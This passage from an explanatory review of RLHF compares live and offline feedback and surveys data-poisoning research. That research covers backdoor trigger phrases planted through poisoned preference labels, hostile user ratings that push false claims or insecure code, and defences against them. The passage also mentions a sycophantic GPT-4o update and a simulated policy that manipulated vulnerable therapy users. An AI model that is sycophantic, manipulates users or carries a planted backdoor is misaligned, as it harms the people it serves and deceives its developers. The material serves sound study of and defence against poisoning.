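The main argument for live feedback is that people can penalize a failure once they see it. Christiano and colleagues' agents needed labels throughout training, which supports this argument, and Williams and colleagues' experiment also gives it some support. Most of the therapy users in that experiment gave sound feedback, and the policy kept treating them well. But the policy could tell users apart, so the sound feedback did not protect the 2% of users who could be manipulated.

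The GPT-4o episode also shows both effects. User approval helped a sycophantic model pass its live test, but within days wider use exposed the sycophancy that offline evaluations had missed. OpenAI's staff reviewed early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and compared the model's behaviour with what they had intended. This review differed from automatically adding each thumbs-up to the reward.

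Fresh labels correct a model best when the rater can see the failure and has no personal reason to approve of it. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the human judges were crowdworkers, not the users who held the misconceptions. Without internet access to check the facts, they usually preferred the truthful explanation, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. Better tools or expert knowledge might help more than additional labels.

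Waiting before asking for a judgement can also help. A traveller may thank a chatbot for a booking and learn only at the airport that it doesn't exist. But the feedback then applies to an old policy. A developer who released a new model every five hours would replace it about 140 times while waiting a month for feedback. Delayed feedback would therefore be more useful for checking whether early ratings can be trusted than for guiding each update.

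### Who reads the exploratory responses?

Someone has to read a bad response before their feedback can train the model to avoid it. Paid raters can agree to this in advance, and their employer can warn them about the content and limit what they see. But people who use a product for advice may act on a reply without knowing it is part of an experiment. Williams and colleagues simulated users partly because repeatedly deploying their models to real people would have been very expensive and might have been unethical.

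The theory of exploration largely leaves out the harm a model can do while exploring, since guarantees such as Xiong and colleagues' don't cover the exploring policy's responses. A poor summary wastes a minute of the user's time, but encouraging someone to stop taking medication could do lasting harm that later labels can't undo.

Even a small test can involve many people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so a test on 0.1% of them would have reached 500,000 people. If 2% of all weekly users were open to the kind of influence that Williams and colleagues simulated, that would be 10 million people.

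A developer can reduce the exposure by testing on volunteers or by screening responses before anyone sees them. But volunteers may be less vulnerable than other users, so their ratings could miss harms to the people most at risk. Screening stops only the failures that the filter recognizes. If the blocked responses are then left out of the training data, the policy gets no penalty for writing them, as happened with Composer's broken tool calls. The developer can avoid this by training on the blocked responses as negative examples, without showing them to users.

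## How exposed is each setting to hostile or careless raters?

In offline RLHF, a hostile rater has to act while the team collects the data. Anyone who publishes or edits the dataset can also change its labels, but nobody can add labels once policy training starts. In online RLHF, a hostile rater can keep adding labels during training, watch how the model changes and adjust tactics. That rater may be a paid annotator or, if a company trains on product ratings, any of its users. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that rewards from fixed rules, such as a program that checks answers, leave no labels to corrupt.

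### Poisoned labels in a fixed dataset

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an annotator who wants a model to behave safely except when a prompt contains a secret phrase. It simulates this attack by altering part of Anthropic's harmlessness data and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the result.

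Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, about 200, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On prompts containing the phrase, it scored the safer response higher only 44% of the time, down from 75%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, even with 10% of the data altered, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the problem.

The policy was harder to corrupt, because the annotator can't choose or score what the policy writes during PPO. The hidden behaviour appeared reliably only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, although 3% was enough with a second pass of training or when the attack was limited to a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for an attacker. But at one point in Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 workers had produced 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, so one prolific worker could come close to 5%.

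Later studies found effects from fewer labels. *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of pairs planted a backdoor through DPO, and other work that manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of labels. These attacks had different aims, so the percentages are not directly comparable. A lower threshold for DPO would still make sense, because it trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a benchmark, PoisonBench, on which poisoning even a small share of the data noticeably changed models' behaviour.

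Imposing a complete policy of the attacker's choice may take much more. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many invented comparisons this requires. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), that analysis shows that the attacker may have to add a large set of them.

### Hostile ratings from users

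A chatbot user can usually write only prompts and ratings, not training examples. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how far such a user could sway a model by approving of false or harmful replies. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on simulated logs, mostly with Kahneman-Tversky optimization.

In one test, 200 of 2,000 ratings were hostile and promoted a claim about an invented animal. When asked to choose between this claim and the truth, the model chose the claim 65% of the time, up from 5%. An attacker who could write directly into the dataset raised this to 97%. Each corrupted example therefore did more damage when written directly into the dataset, but far more people can rate a chatbot than edit its training data.

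About 100 hostile ratings measurably increased how often the model chose a false financial claim. With 10,000 ordinary ratings mixed in, the model still chose the claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of bad ratings matters more than their share, whereas Rando and Tramèr's results suggested that the share matters more. If Hillel and colleagues are right, a large user base won't dilute an attack.

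Effects on open-ended answers were much weaker. The model usually reverted to what it had learned earlier, and even 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. Code was an exception, with an insecure pattern in 60% of solutions after 200 hostile ratings. With DPO, the reported effect was 11% on forced choices and 5% on open questions. These numbers are far lower than the main results, though the paper calls them comparable.

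The experiment trained each model once on a stored log, so it shows what one update could do, but not whether honest users would correct the false claim in the next round or whether the attacker could build on it.

### How errors spread

Suppose 1,000 labels compare summaries A and B of the beach post, and a hostile rater reverses 50 votes for B, or 5% of the labels. As before, the reference policy writes B 20% of the time, B's true reward is one point higher, and $\beta=0.5$. Honest raters choose B in 73% of comparisons, and the best policy writes B 65% of the time.

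In a fixed dataset, the reversals leave B with about 681 wins. The estimated reward gap falls from 1 to 0.76, and the trained policy writes B 53% of the time. More training on the same labels won't change this, but a team that finds the 50 reversed labels can correct them and retrain.

Now suppose the labels arrive online in ten batches of 100, and the team refits the reward and policy to all the labels so far after each batch. Every pair in the first batch compares A with B. In later batches, the current policy writes both summaries in each pair. Without an attack, the policy would write B about 65% of the time from the first update on.

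If the rater reverses the same 50 labels in the first batch, B wins 23 of the 100 comparisons, and the policy then writes B 2% of the time. About four of the next 100 pairs compare A with B, and the rest compare a summary with itself. If the counts match their averages, the policy writes B 20% of the time after all ten batches. After 20 batches with no further attack, it writes B 47% of the time.

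Honest labels repair the damage here even if nobody finds the false ones, but slowly, because the early reversals removed most of the comparisons that could have corrected them. Showing raters more pairs of A and B would speed up the repair.

### Guarantees with false labels

For fixed data, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the best possible guarantees in related settings worsen in proportion to the share of data that is corrupted. Collecting more data does not remove this loss if the share of false labels stays the same.

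Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend DPO without trying to identify the false labels. Their theory covers policies whose probabilities depend on a weighted sum of known features. Reversing a label then changes the pair's contribution to the gradient by a fixed amount:

$$s_i=\beta\,\|\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\|$$

Here $\psi$ lists a response's features. The score $s_i$ does not depend on which response is labeled preferred, so a team can calculate it before training. If at most $C$ labels are false, the method removes the $C$ pairs with the highest scores. A softer version gives those pairs less weight instead.

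Removal also discards honest labels on the pairs that differ most, so it can make training worse when there is no attack. The simplest form of the guarantee is no better than the largest change that $C$ reversals could make to the gradient of ordinary DPO, so it doesn't prove that removal helps. Yang and colleagues say their theory does not rank the methods. In experiments on three preference datasets, removal helped most when the false labels were concentrated on high-scoring pairs. Tests on policies more complex than those the theory covers were small and preliminary.

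Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, analysed online learning from comparisons in which an attacker sees each honest label and may reverse up to $C$ of them. With $d$ known features and $T$ rounds, the regret on true reward, without a KL penalty, is

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\gamma}+\frac{d\,C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities, and $\tilde O$ omits logarithmic factors. With a million comparisons, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. Ignoring constants, 1,000 false labels (0.1%) would therefore cost about as much as learning from honest raters, and 1% would cost ten times as much. Di and colleagues prove that hardly any algorithm could do better.

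One algorithm gives less weight to labels on unfamiliar comparisons, where one false label can change the estimate most. This weighting conflicts with deliberate exploration, which selects such comparisons.

False labels do more harm if the developer cares most about rare bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measure a policy by its average reward in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. When $\alpha$ is 5%, the part of their regret bound due to ordinary learning is about 4.5 times as large as when they average over all cases, and the part due to false labels is 20 times as large. Their weighted method had lower regret than an unweighted version in simulations of four attacks.

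### Several imperfect raters

Counting reversed labels doesn't suit a rater who is only slightly biased. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, instead add up how far each rater's choice probabilities stray from those of an ideal rater. Every round, $M$ raters judge the same pair. If the ideal rater would prefer the first response with probability $p_t^*$ and rater $m$ does so with probability $p_t^m$, the deviation budget $\omega$ is a limit on the total:

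$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|p_t^m-p_t^*\big|\le\omega\quad\text{for every rater }m$$

When the learner knows how its actions affect its surroundings, and leaving out the number of features, the regret is

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{T/M}+\omega\Big)$$

Suppose four raters judge 10,000 pairs. The first term is 50. If each rater is off by half a percentage point on every pair, $\omega$ is also 50. If they are off by five points, $\omega$ is 500. Switching to 16 raters would lower the first term to 25 by averaging out more of the random error, but $\omega$ would stay at 500 because the raters share the same bias.

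Shi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the regret that $\omega$ adds in the worst case. If $\omega$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds, no method can guarantee that the average shortfall will shrink to zero. A method that treats biased labels as honest can have regret of about $\omega\sqrt T$, which for $\omega=50$ in this example is 5,000 instead of roughly 100. These results are theoretical, with no supporting experiments.

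### Disagreement and fatigue

Fatigue adds to the deviation budget in the same way as lying. If raters are five points off during the last hour of every eight-hour shift, the budget keeps growing in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the bounds describe the worst case, and random errors do less harm than targeted ones. In the beach example, random errors would have to affect about 11% of the labels to do the same damage as 5% targeted reversals, and B would still win most comparisons. Tired raters who start to favour copied sentences or long answers are a bigger problem because their errors are all in the same direction.

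Honest disagreement also makes hostile labels hard to spot. In Bai and colleagues' study, researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on about 37% of comparisons, many times the share of labels that Rando and Tramèr altered. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF's tolerance of such disagreement may also help it resist poisoning.

Some raters disagree with the majority because their tastes differ, not because they are careless or hostile. Shi and colleagues assume a single ideal rater, so they treat such a minority as a source of error, and they leave groups with different goals to future work. A filter that removes everyone who disagrees with the majority would exclude this minority's feedback along with the attackers'.

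Users have less reason than paid annotators to be careful. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that users have no incentive or duty to judge consistently, and proposes a method for estimating how attentive each user is.

### Finding and removing bad labels

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tested filters for careless and hostile users. They trained a classifier on 200 messages to recognize unsafe language. Each simulated user contributed about ten messages and labels. The filters removed labels that disagreed with the predictions of models trained on the rest of the data. One version also removed all labels from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. The table shows the classifier's error rates.

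| Users | No filter | Suspect labels removed | Suspect users and labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All helpful | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Half reverse most of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Half are careless with most of their labels | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Half send only disguised unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

The filter that looked at each user's whole record helped against users who reversed labels, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. Both filters made the last case worse, probably because models trained on contaminated data can mistake honest labels for false ones. The test used a small classifier rather than RLHF. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier finding that existing defences gave only limited protection against reversed labels in preference data.

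An online team can run the same filters on each batch, but it has less time and, early on, less data on each user. It could also cap how many labels each person contributes. A cap would have stopped a single worker from supplying 5% of a dataset, but a user with many accounts could get around it. The weights that Di and colleagues and Ni and Lai tested in simulation limit the influence of each comparison, not each person, so they don't replace a cap. None of these studies tested a cap.

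Held-out questions with trusted answers can expose careless raters, and both Ziegler and colleagues' supplier and Ju and colleagues used known answers to remove them. A hostile rater can escape this check by answering those questions honestly. Held-out labels can also show that a model has become worse in general, but Rando and Tramèr's reward models passed such a test.

Delaying updates gives a team time to check labels before the model learns from them, but it also means training on older responses. If the checks fail, rolling back to an earlier model limits the damage. OpenAI restored an earlier model within about a day when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but that was not a test against hostile raters, and none of the studies here tested delay or rollback against them.

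Restoring an old model leaves the false labels in the data, where they would corrupt the next model too. In the beach example, a team that found the 50 reversals after ten batches could correct them and refit everything, and the model would immediately go back to writing B 65% of the time. A team that makes small updates and never starts over, as Asghari and colleagues do, would have to return to a version saved before the attack and train again from there.
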